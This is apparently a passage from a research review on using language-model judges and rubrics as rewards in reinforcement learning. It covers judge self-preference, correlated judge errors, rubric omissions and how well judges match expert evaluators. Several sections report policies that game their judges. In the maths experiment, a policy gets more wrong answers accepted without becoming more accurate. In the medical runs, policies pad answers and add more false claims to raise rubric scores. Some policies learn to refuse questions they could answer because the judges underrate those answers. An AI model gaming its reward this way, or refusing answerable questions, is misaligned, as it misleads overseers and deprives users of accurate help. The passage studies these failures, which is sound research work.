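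In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had 25 customer-service agents, built on models from six developers, talk to simulated customers. A program checked whether each agent had completed its task, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored the conversations from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 overall, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for agents built on Claude models than for other agents.

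Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this gap to the Claude judge's self-preference, but it would also appear if GPT-5.5 marked Claude agents down. The two judges' rankings still correlated at 0.92. The Claude judge ranked all three OpenAI agents above every Claude agent, although the two agents with the best record of completed tasks were both Claude models.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), judges decided whether agents working on machine-learning tasks had cheated by using a planted shortcut. Neither the Claude judge nor the GPT judge treated its own family significantly differently from others. A judge from a third family, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of the runs and with Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.5%. Whether an agent took a shortcut is a more definite question than which of eight medical answers is best, so it probably leaves less room for subjective judgment.

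But the rankings hold up mainly because the models differ so much. When two of the customer-service agents had nearly equal success rates, the Claude judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs that were further apart. GRPO compares several responses from one policy to the same prompt, and these are usually close in quality too, so a stable leaderboard is weak evidence that a judge will be reliable in training.

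### What a policy can learn from a related judge

If a judge adds the same bonus to everything its own model family writes, the bonus can change which model ranks first on a leaderboard. It has no effect in GRPO, because every response in a group comes from the same policy, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the advantages unchanged.

A preference that varies between the policy's responses has a different effect from a constant one. In the table below, both biased judges add 0.10 to scores on average, but the second adds more to responses with familiar phrasing.

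| Response | Faithful score | Same bonus for all | Bonus for familiar phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the faithful scores or the constant bonus, response A has an advantage of +1.41 and B has zero. With the varying bonus, the two advantages swap, so training makes the familiar-sounding response more likely instead of the best one. A study of finished models would find the same average family lift under either bonus, so a developer can't infer from a lift of 6.7 points how much harm a judge would do in training.

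Rubric judges can't add a bonus directly, but they can be lenient about unmet criteria. Suppose a judge credits a fifth of the unmet points in everything its family writes. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.92, and 0.4 becomes 0.52. The gaps between scores and the standard deviation both shrink by a fifth, so again the advantages don't change. Leniency has to be uneven to affect the policy, for example if the judge overlooks missing content only in confident-sounding responses.

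Awuni and colleagues' likelihood result suggests that some family preference is uneven in this way, because some of a policy's responses are more predictable to the judge than others, and a judge that favours predictable text would give those higher scores. But they compared answers from different models, and predictability may vary much less among one policy's responses.

Many judge preferences that vary between responses probably have little to do with model family. In Ansari and colleagues' medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the judge, the question and the model that wrote the answer. That difference is larger than the average self-preference. Longer answers may have been better, but if most judges share a bias towards length, choosing one from another family won't remove it.

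A training experiment with maths problems also suggests that what a policy learns from a related judge can work on unrelated ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B was both the policy and the judge, and the judge didn't see the correct answers. In three of five runs, the judge passed 16 to 21 percentage points more of the policy's answers by the end of training, but accuracy did not measurably change.

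A much smaller Qwen judge then marked the answers from two of those runs. It accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones, up from 35% before training. Its acceptance rate hardly changed for a run in which the Gemma judge hadn't been fooled. The policy had apparently learned to write answers that judges in general would accept, not just Gemma. The judging procedure made far more difference than the model family. When the Qwen judge had to solve each problem itself before seeing the answer, it accepted only one or two of 196 wrong answers from each run.

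### Why panels mix families

A panel of judges from several families might do better than a judge from any single family, because it can stop one family's favouritism from deciding the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The two kinds reached different results in 18.5% of comparisons.

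Biases can also cancel when judges' scores are averaged. In one four-judge panel from Apartsin and Aperstein, GPT-3.5-turbo tended to score longer responses lower and SmolLM2 tended to score them higher, and the panel's average score had almost no correlation with length. Averaging only has this effect when the biases point in different directions, and here they may have done so because the judges differed in ability as well as in family.

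The main hope is that judges from different families make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly reject 10% of good answers and wrongly accept 10% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three reject the same good answer only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If their errors always coincide, this happens 10% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing.

| The panel rejects an answer if | Good answers rejected, independent errors | Bad answers accepted, independent errors | Either error, if errors coincide |
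|---|---|---|---|
| all three judges reject it | 0.1% | 27.1% | 10% |
| at least two reject it | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10% |
| any one rejects it | 27.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

Requiring unanimity makes one kind of error very rare but the other more common than with a single judge. This suits a researcher who wants to be sure before calling something a mistake, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as undeserved only if the whole panel rejected it. As a training reward, the same rule would let a policy keep any credit that at least one of the three judges accepted. Requiring all three to accept would be much stricter, but it would reject more than a quarter of good answers.

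Majority voting treats both errors alike and limits the influence of any one biased judge. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen policies to write feedback on stories, then had a larger model from each family vote on the results. A judge that favours the smaller model from its own family can change the vote only when the other two judges disagree. The rewards came from separate models trained on human ratings, so none of the three families served as a judge during training.

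Weighted votes can let one judge largely decide the result of a mixed panel. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child safety benchmark, uses judges from three developers to rate the risk in a response from 1 to 5. The weights, chosen to match human labels, are 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A response is unacceptable if its weighted score is 1.7 or more. If Claude gives a 2 and the others give 1, the score is 1.7, so Claude alone can fail a response. If Claude gives a 1 and the others give 3, the score is 1.6 and the response passes.

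### How often judges make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how far real judges are from being independent. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. For the nine judges in the study, the average correlation was 0.391, so they were worth about 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

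Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so the choice of judges matters. But the average combines same-family and cross-family pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the overlap a developer could avoid by using judges from different families.

To apply a correlation of 0.391 to the earlier example, suppose that the three judges give identical verdicts on 39.1% of answers and err independently on the rest. All three would then reject about 4% of good answers, forty times the figure for independent errors. A majority would reject 5.6% instead of 2.8%. The exact numbers depend on how the errors overlap, but a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges erred independently.

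Judges from different developers can overlap even more. On two sets of science questions, Apartsin and Aperstein's judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave identical accuracy verdicts on every item. Apartsin and Aperstein present this as capable judges converging on the truth. But the verdicts didn't match the answer key perfectly, so the judges all disagreed with it on the same items. Some of those disagreements may be due to errors in the key, which relied on exact matching and could have marked a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

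Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the scores of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, to see if this helped compare agents of similar quality. Averaging ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of 87 close pairs, as often as the Claude Opus 4.8 judge alone. They attribute this to the judges getting the same pairs wrong. Their other results only partly support this explanation. Of the 60 close pairs that at least one of five scoring methods got wrong, only 4 were misjudged by all five, and 22 by just one. But one method was a simple satisfaction rating and another pooled several judges, so this isn't a clean count of independent errors.

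A developer could give less weight to judges that disagree with the rest, as Apartsin and Aperstein do. Their method still worked well when they added six judges that scored at random to four competent ones, since random scores don't agree with each other. When they instead added five bad judges that all shared the same error, the bad judges' scores became the consensus and the ranking reversed. The method relies on models from different developers not sharing errors in this way. But Goel and colleagues (2025), cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), found that models from different developers are making increasingly similar mistakes.

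Shared errors can also make a policy too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes policies that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge underrated answers of that kind. A jury of judges didn't correct this when its members all underrated those answers.

### Isolating family in a training experiment

A clean test would train copies of one policy against judges from different families that were equally accurate and equally lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues' main comparison instead varies the judge's strength and keeps its developer the same. Both training judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, are OpenAI models, and so is GPT-5.4, one of the three models on the reference panel.

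The overlap with the panel probably makes their exploitation rates too low, if it has any effect. If GPT-5.4 shares a blind spot with the training judge, it accepts the undeserved credit, and the panel is no longer unanimous. The overlap could also have made OpenAI judges look more accurate when Mahmoud and colleagues selected them, because the selection used the panel's majority vote, which GPT-5.4 decided whenever the other two members disagreed.

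Other experiments vary the family, but not by itself. Wang paired one policy with a smaller judge from another family, but cautions that this isn't a clean test of a judge weaker than its policy, because the family changed too and the judge solved problems about as well as the policy. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains a Qwen policy to act as a caregiver, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge, and then has a DeepSeek judge score the finished policy's responses. This could reveal a preference specific to Qwen models, but it can't show how the policy would have turned out if DeepSeek had judged it during training.

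In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Llama policy fooled its fine-tuned Qwen judge more thoroughly than the two Qwen policies did. This shows that a policy can exploit a judge from another family. It doesn't show that an unrelated judge is easier to fool, because the starting models differed in more than family.

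## What happens when the rubric leaves something out?

Even a flawless judge can only reward what the rubric mentions, so a policy can add padding or false statements without losing reward if no criterion penalises them. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the reference panel compare the starting model's responses with those of the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel's three models usually preferred the trained policy when they judged with the rubric, but usually preferred the starting model when they judged without it.

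### One panel, two verdicts

The comparison used 500 medical prompts. In the rubric-free version, the three judge models on the panel each saw a question and two responses. They rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five general qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and then gave each response an overall mark. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the scores.

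The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same models judged both times, so the reversal can't come from one judge being weaker than another. The table covers the 432 prompts on which a majority of the panel picked a winner both times.

| | Without the rubric, the starting model wins | Without the rubric, the trained policy wins |
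|---|---|---|
| With the rubric, the starting model wins | 51 | 8 |
| With the rubric, the trained policy wins | 304 | 69 |

On 304 prompts, or 70.4%, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it. The rubric verdict also barely predicted the verdict without the rubric. The panel without the rubric picked the starting model 86% of the time when the rubric verdict favoured that model, and 82% of the time when it favoured the trained policy.

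The table's cells don't quite match the headline figures. They give 86.3% for the trained policy with the rubric and 82.2% for the starting model without it. Mahmoud and colleagues don't state the denominators of the headline percentages, but the two can't both be shares of all 500 prompts under the table's majority rule. The counts would then be 429 and 392, which are 56 and 37 more than in the table. Each extra prompt would have to be a tie in the other comparison, making 93 ties, but the table leaves out only 68 prompts. The headline figures probably treat ties differently. The conclusion is the same either way, and it is stronger on the 255 prompts where all three judges agreed in both comparisons (91.4% and 84.7%).

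### What the panel disliked

| Quality (1 to 7) | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The fall in conciseness is by far the largest change, but the fall in factual correctness is more worrying in medical advice. On the judges' scale, a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so a drop of 0.85 corresponds to roughly one more false claim per response. All three judges gave the trained policy lower overall scores, by between 0.74 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 1.39 (Gemini 3 Pro).

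The panel's instructions were to count false claims and to rate a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That nearly describes the two models being compared, so some of the overall decline may reflect the instructions. The panel's ratings don't show whether human evaluators would share its preference.

The panel preferred the starting model in all four main runs, but training with a stronger judge cut the decline in the overall mark by more than half in both medicine and science. In medicine, the mark fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. (The second figure differs slightly from the 1.02 above, probably because this comparison uses GPT-5.4 alone.) In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even the policy with the smallest decline, trained on science with the stronger judge,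 beat its starting model only 37.6% of the time.

### Rubrics mostly list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what rubrics can easily express. A rubric's author can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good response should contain, but nobody can list every way a response might mislead, wander off the subject or bury its main point.

To measure the imbalance, they had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which concern errors and unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The model could not classify the remaining 1.1%. All the weights are positive, so an absence-based criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", earns points when the response avoids the fault.

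| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by starting model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
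| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids specified content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest criteria to meet because a sentence telling the user to consult a doctor fits almost any medical response. The policy more than doubled its success on these criteria, yet the panel without the rubric rated its responses slightly less safe than before.

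The absence-based criteria could have done little to stop this. The presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, so their gain of 14.9 percentage points added about 13.4 points to the rubric score (out of 100). The absence-based loss subtracted less than 0.2 points. Even if the policy had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, far less than it gained.

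But giving these criteria more weight might not have been enough. After training, the policy met slightly more of the "contains no errors" criteria, yet the same three models rated its factual correctness lower when they judged without the rubric. Some of these criteria may cover only particular errors. The judges may also check for mistakes less thoroughly when accuracy is one of 26 questions on a list. The category is small, so the increase could also be chance.

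Presence-based criteria reward accuracy, but only in the statement they require. For example, one criterion gives credit for stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A response that states this and then explains the consequences incorrectly still gets the credit.

### A longer answer with one false claim

Suppose somebody asks what their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take for a headache. A short answer recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen and aspirin, which raise the risk of bleeding. A longer answer gives the same advice and adds two useful points, but it also includes the false claim that vitamin K supplements are harmless with warfarin. These supplements can weaken the drug's effect and put the father at risk of a clot.

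| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol instead of ibuprofen or aspirin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains the bleeding risk | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Warns that several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Describes headaches that need urgent care | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **15** | **9** | **15** |

A flawless judge gives the short answer 0.60 and the long one 1.00. Many doctors would prefer the short one, because the father might act on the false claim in the long answer.

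Adding a criterion for factual accuracy helps only if it carries enough weight. With a weight of 1, the short answer scores 10 out of 16 and the long one 15 out of 16. The two answers tie when the new criterion has a weight of 6, the combined weight of the two points the short answer missed, which makes accuracy 29% of the rubric. The absence-based criteria in the RubricHub data together make up less than a third of that share.

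A third answer with the two useful points and no mention of vitamin K would also score 1.00, so the reward doesn't favour the false claim itself. Training makes both long answers more likely than the short one. A policy with accurate medical knowledge would mostly write the accurate version, but a 7-billion-parameter model that tries to mention everything will get some of it wrong.

### More claims and more false claims

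On the same 500 prompts, the trained policy's average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Its responses also contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues then checked whether rubric scores rose along with these increases. They compared responses to the same prompt from eight points in training, using 500 prompts to study length and 200 to study claims.

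| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Responses that met more presence-based criteria were longer and contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. This fits the warfarin example. If a tenth of a policy's claims are wrong, a response with 10 claims contains one error on average and a response with 30 contains three, even though the policy is no less accurate about each fact.

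We have to compare responses within each prompt because pooling them all hides the pattern. Suppose we look at the responses to two prompts before and after training.

| Prompt | Stage | Criteria met | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | before | 60% | 1 |
| Easy | after | 70% | 2 |
| Hard | before | 20% | 5 |
| Hard | after | 30% | 6 |

On both prompts, the policy meets more criteria after training and makes one more false claim. But the correlation across all four rows is −0.88, so meeting more criteria appears to go with making fewer false claims. This happens because responses to the hard prompt meet few criteria and contain many false claims both before and after training. To remove this effect, Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average from its values. Doing the same in this example changes the correlation to +1. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

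Subtracting the averages removes differences between prompts, but not changes over time. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be positively correlated within prompts, even if they are unrelated. The correlation of 0.20 with incorrect claims is also weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation. These numbers support the claim that rubric gains, length and errors grew together, but they can't establish that the presence-based criteria caused the growth.

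### HealthBench as a contrast

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria included many more penalties. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench prompts with the same policy, the trained model declined much less.

| | RubricHub prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on absence-based criteria | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| Growth in response length | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
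| Change in factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Change in conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Change in overall mark | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Trained policy wins with the rubric but loses without it | 70.4% | 33.0% |

HealthBench's better balance can't explain why quality judged without a rubric fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, though Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects as consistent with it. The policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria, and its training rubrics had the same 8.6% share whichever prompts it was later tested on. Something about the prompts must explain the difference, perhaps that they call for shorter responses and leave the policy less room to show what it has learned.

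The last row is better evidence for the explanation because HealthBench's criteria do affect it. The verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of HealthBench prompts, against 27.8% of the other prompts. The higher agreement could be because HealthBench includes more penalties, but it could also be because physicians wrote its criteria, whereas language models wrote RubricHub's.

The HealthBench result also makes an earlier check less reassuring. Under the strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose by about half during training, but the panel, which had no rubric, rated the final responses to HealthBench's own prompts slightly lower than the starting model's. The physicians' rubric, too, rewarded completeness more than the panel did.

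### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic?

A later study with different models, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), found a larger decline and disputed the cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts three times, with different random seeds. The average score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a second set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which concern whether a response gets the main decision right. In a typical failure, the response didn't advise seeking emergency care until two thousand characters in.

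Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. In a repeat of the medical runs, the score on the second set of criteria had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. Developers therefore can't count on the long initial period of improvement they might expect from the simple model of completeness and readability.

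In the most useful experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
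| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about one point, so only the first change had an effect distinguishable from noise. The unnecessary test is a clear case of omission because no criterion forbade it, and adding it did not lower the reward. The deleted recommendation is a different problem. The rubric could well have included it, but one criterion among thirty is worth little, and a response can make up the loss by naming an item or two.

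This second problem led the researchers to blame the weighted sum. They kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts turned into a reward, which clearly made a difference. After training, the score on the physicians' agreed criteria was 26.0 with the weighted sum, 34.9 when a group of criteria earned credit only if the response met all of them, and 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave one mark.

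Omissions from the rubric may still contribute to the loss. The two changes recovered 32% and 38% of it, which leaves most of it unexplained. A judge giving a single overall mark can also penalize faults that no criterion mentions, so part of the advantage of this kind of scoring may come from filling gaps in the rubric. Judge error probably contributed too. After training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed responses on nearly half of the physicians' criteria where a stronger judge didn't, up from about a quarter before.

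Length alone doesn't explain the decline well. A policy with half the response limit wrote answers 42% shorter but scored 27.1 on the agreed criteria, hardly better than before. Longer responses don't always come with a decline either. The writing policy improved by 16 points on a comparable measure, and both rubric-free judges almost always preferred it to the untrained model. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

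Separating the two accounts properly would require training otherwise identical policies on rubrics that differ only in the weight they give to absence-based criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues list this kind of experiment as future work. Until then, the edits are the best evidence that some omissions go unpenalized, and how much of the decline those omissions explain is unknown.

### How much do rubrics miss?

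In theory, the possible error depends on the weight of what is missing. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, of which the rubric contains only some. Let $g_U$ be the average update that the true reward would produce, $g_R$ the update from the incomplete rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

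$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_i |w_{I,i}|.$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The sum is the total missing weight, so the two updates are identical if nothing is missing. Nobody knows the missing weights, and the bound gives only the largest possible error.

An intermediate step in the proof is more informative because it uses the standard deviation of the missing part of the reward instead of the total weight. A missing criterion therefore does no harm while all of the policy's responses meet it, or all fail it. For example, a rubric with no penalty for padding is safe as long as every response is equally concise. The omission starts to matter when sampled responses vary in length and the longer ones score better.

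Rezaei and colleagues also looked for missing criteria in practice. During training, they had o3-mini compare pairs of responses and write criteria for differences that the rubric didn't cover. People had written the original rubrics, with about 10 criteria per general prompt and 18 per expert prompt, so human-written rubrics have gaps too. The added criteria often concerned evidence for claims and practical feasibility, and one was to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", a problem similar to the one Mahmoud and colleagues found in their policy. However, Rezaei and colleagues had told o3-mini to look for criteria that separate helpful responses from ones that game the system, so finding some is unsurprising.

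Another approach treats a human-written rubric as the standard. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) defines rubric recall as the share of human criteria that at least one model-written criterion matches. The human criteria include requirements that the user never stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Judges' accuracy in choosing the better of two responses was about 27 percentage points lower with rubrics they had written themselves than with the human ones. The pairs were difficult by design, and in many of them the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary responses.

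Models sometimes think of the right criteria but leave them out of the final rubric. On merger and acquisition tasks, *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) reports that a pool of candidate criteria covered most of an expert's rubric, but much of that coverage was lost when a model cut the pool down to a short list. The final evaluation used only four tasks. The RubricHub rubrics for the 500 medical prompts already average about 26 criteria, and adding more things to include wouldn't correct their imbalance.

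The standard used to check a rubric can also hide its omissions. *Rubricon* (2026) breaks a user's prompt into separate requirements and has a model label each as covered, partly covered or uncovered by the rubric. A general criterion such as "the response is well-organized" doesn't count as coverage. This is a strict test of whether the rubric includes what the user requested, but it can miss requirements the user didn't state. The person asking about warfarin would be unlikely to specify that the answer shouldn't contain false claims about vitamin K, so a rubric could cover every requirement in the prompt and still have no penalty for false claims.

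*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) borrows a term from educational testing, construct underrepresentation, for a test that covers too little of what it is meant to measure. Five simulated experts propose objectives for a task, and the method compares the importance of each objective, $W$, with the share of the rubric devoted to it, $A$:

$$\text{representativeness}=1-\mathrm{JSD}(W\,\|\,A).$$

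JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose accuracy, completeness and brevity have importances of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a rubric weights them 10%, 90% and 0%. Its representativeness is still fairly high, at 0.76, even though it ignores brevity and nearly ignores accuracy. A single coverage figure is therefore a poor guide to what a policy might learn to neglect.

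A rubric can favour breadth even when it includes penalties. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, including negatively weighted ones for inaccuracy, irrelevance and verbosity. Longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's research agents still tended to score higher, with correlations between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues attribute this largely to longer reports containing more relevant information, but they can't rule out a bias towards length.

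Google's agent produced 111 citations, 81% of them accurate, and Perplexity's produced 31, 90% of them accurate. Google's therefore had roughly 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, compared with 28 and 3 for Perplexity's. Of the three agents tested, Google's had the highest rubric score and Perplexity's the lowest. That order may be right for a reader who wants wide coverage and will check the sources, but a reader who intends to rely on every citation would probably rank them differently.

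## How close do judges, with or without a rubric, come to human evaluators?

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained medical policy with the rubric and the starting model without it. To trust the second verdict over the first, we have to assume that a panel without the rubric judges roughly as a doctor would. No doctor compared those responses, so the evidence for this assumption has to come from the panel's instructions and from how well similar judges have matched people elsewhere.

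### A panel without the rubric still has criteria

The rubric-free panel never saw the criteria written for a prompt, but its instructions amounted to a short, general rubric. The instructions explained what the marks meant for each of the five qualities, including completeness and safety. A response earned a 7 for conciseness only if "every sentence earns its place". The judges also had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors.

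Only completeness rewards a policy that has learned to write more. Conciseness and relevance both penalise padding, so a policy can lose marks twice for one pointless paragraph. Factual correctness depends on the number of errors rather than the share of claims that are wrong, so a policy can also lose marks by making more claims, even if each claim is as reliable as before.

The judges could weigh the five qualities as they saw fit in the overall mark, and the result depends heavily on those weights. Training raised the completeness mark by 1.07 points and lowered the other four by an average of 1.25. An evaluator who put 54% of the weight on completeness and divided the rest equally would therefore rate the two models about the same. If the evaluator didn't care about conciseness, a 40% weight on completeness would be enough for the models to come out even. A medical student revising for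 an exam might well care that much about completeness, but a worried patient probably wouldn't.

The panel's priorities make sense for medical advice, where a false claim can do harm whatever else the answer says. But the researchers chose those priorities, and their experiment compared a long list of prompt-specific criteria with a short general list that happened to include the faults the long one mostly left out.

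### Agreement with experts on single criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues did compare the panel with people on a narrower task. Medical and science experts had made about 3,200 marks in each field, recording whether answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met individual criteria. The judges then marked the same criteria.

Agreement was measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". F1 for "met" is high if the judge marks as met most of the criteria that the experts did, and few that they didn't. Suppose experts mark 60 of 100 criteria as met and 40 as unmet, and a judge agrees on 52 of the 60 and 29 of the 40. The judge disagrees with the experts on 19 criteria, and its macro-F1 is about 80.

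| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, counting only unanimous rejections as unmet | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's scores are in the range that two earlier benchmarks report for agreement between human experts, so a judge may not be able to do much better. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, is also in that range, and it slightly outscored GPT-5.4 in both fields. These scores are therefore no reason to think that the panel is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel rejected about a fifth of the new credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, and experts might have agreed with either.

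The results for GPT-4o-mini are more secure, since it agreed with experts less often than any member of the panel did. It was only 4 to 6 points behind the panel's unanimous verdict, a modest gap given that most of the new credit it gave the policy trained on its scores was undeserved. However, the experts marked only older models' answers, not the kind of text a policy writes after training on a judge's scores.

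Judges may not reach a macro-F1 of 80 on other data either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave HealthBench criteria to five current judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them small and all on low reasoning settings. The judges' majority verdict reached a macro-F1 of 68 against the physicians' majority verdict.

The rubric-free panel had to judge whether one whole response was better than another, and neither comparison covers that. A judge could check single criteria well and still weigh length against accuracy differently from a doctor.

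### Experts compare research plans before and after training

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare whole responses. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. Another model read published machine-learning papers, extracted a research goal from each, and wrote criteria for a good plan. Ten criteria were kept for each goal.

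The training judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. It gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as avoiding overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. Plans longer than 750 words lost reward.

The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 goals, three experts compared a plan from the starting model with one from the trained model. They had 45 minutes for each comparison.

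| Question to the experts | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which better addresses the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| **Overall score for usefulness** | **70.0%** |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts' average score for usefulness rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The policy therefore became more useful to its intended users, even though it was trained with a judge no more capable than itself.

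The trained plans covered more of what the goal required but were more complicated and slightly less clear, much as the medical policy's answers became more complete and less concise. The experts thought the gain in the plans was worth the loss, but the panel didn't think so of the medical answers. We therefore can't tell whether evaluators will like a result just from knowing which qualities improved and which got worse.

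Several differences between the studies could explain why they reached opposite conclusions. Omissions may matter more in a research plan, where a missing control experiment can ruin the project, than in medical advice, where a reader may not need every possible cause of a headache. The research plans also had a word limit, which kept them from growing longer as the medical answers did. Finally, the experts evaluated plans from training step 100, a checkpoint that Goel and colleagues had selected with the help of a stronger judge. Their study shows that rubric training can produce responses that experts prefer, but not that experts would still prefer them after much longer training.

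### How well judges predicted the experts' choices

Three frontier models compared the same pairs of plans as the experts, using the same guidelines. The table shows how often each model picked the same plan as most of the experts.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's κ |
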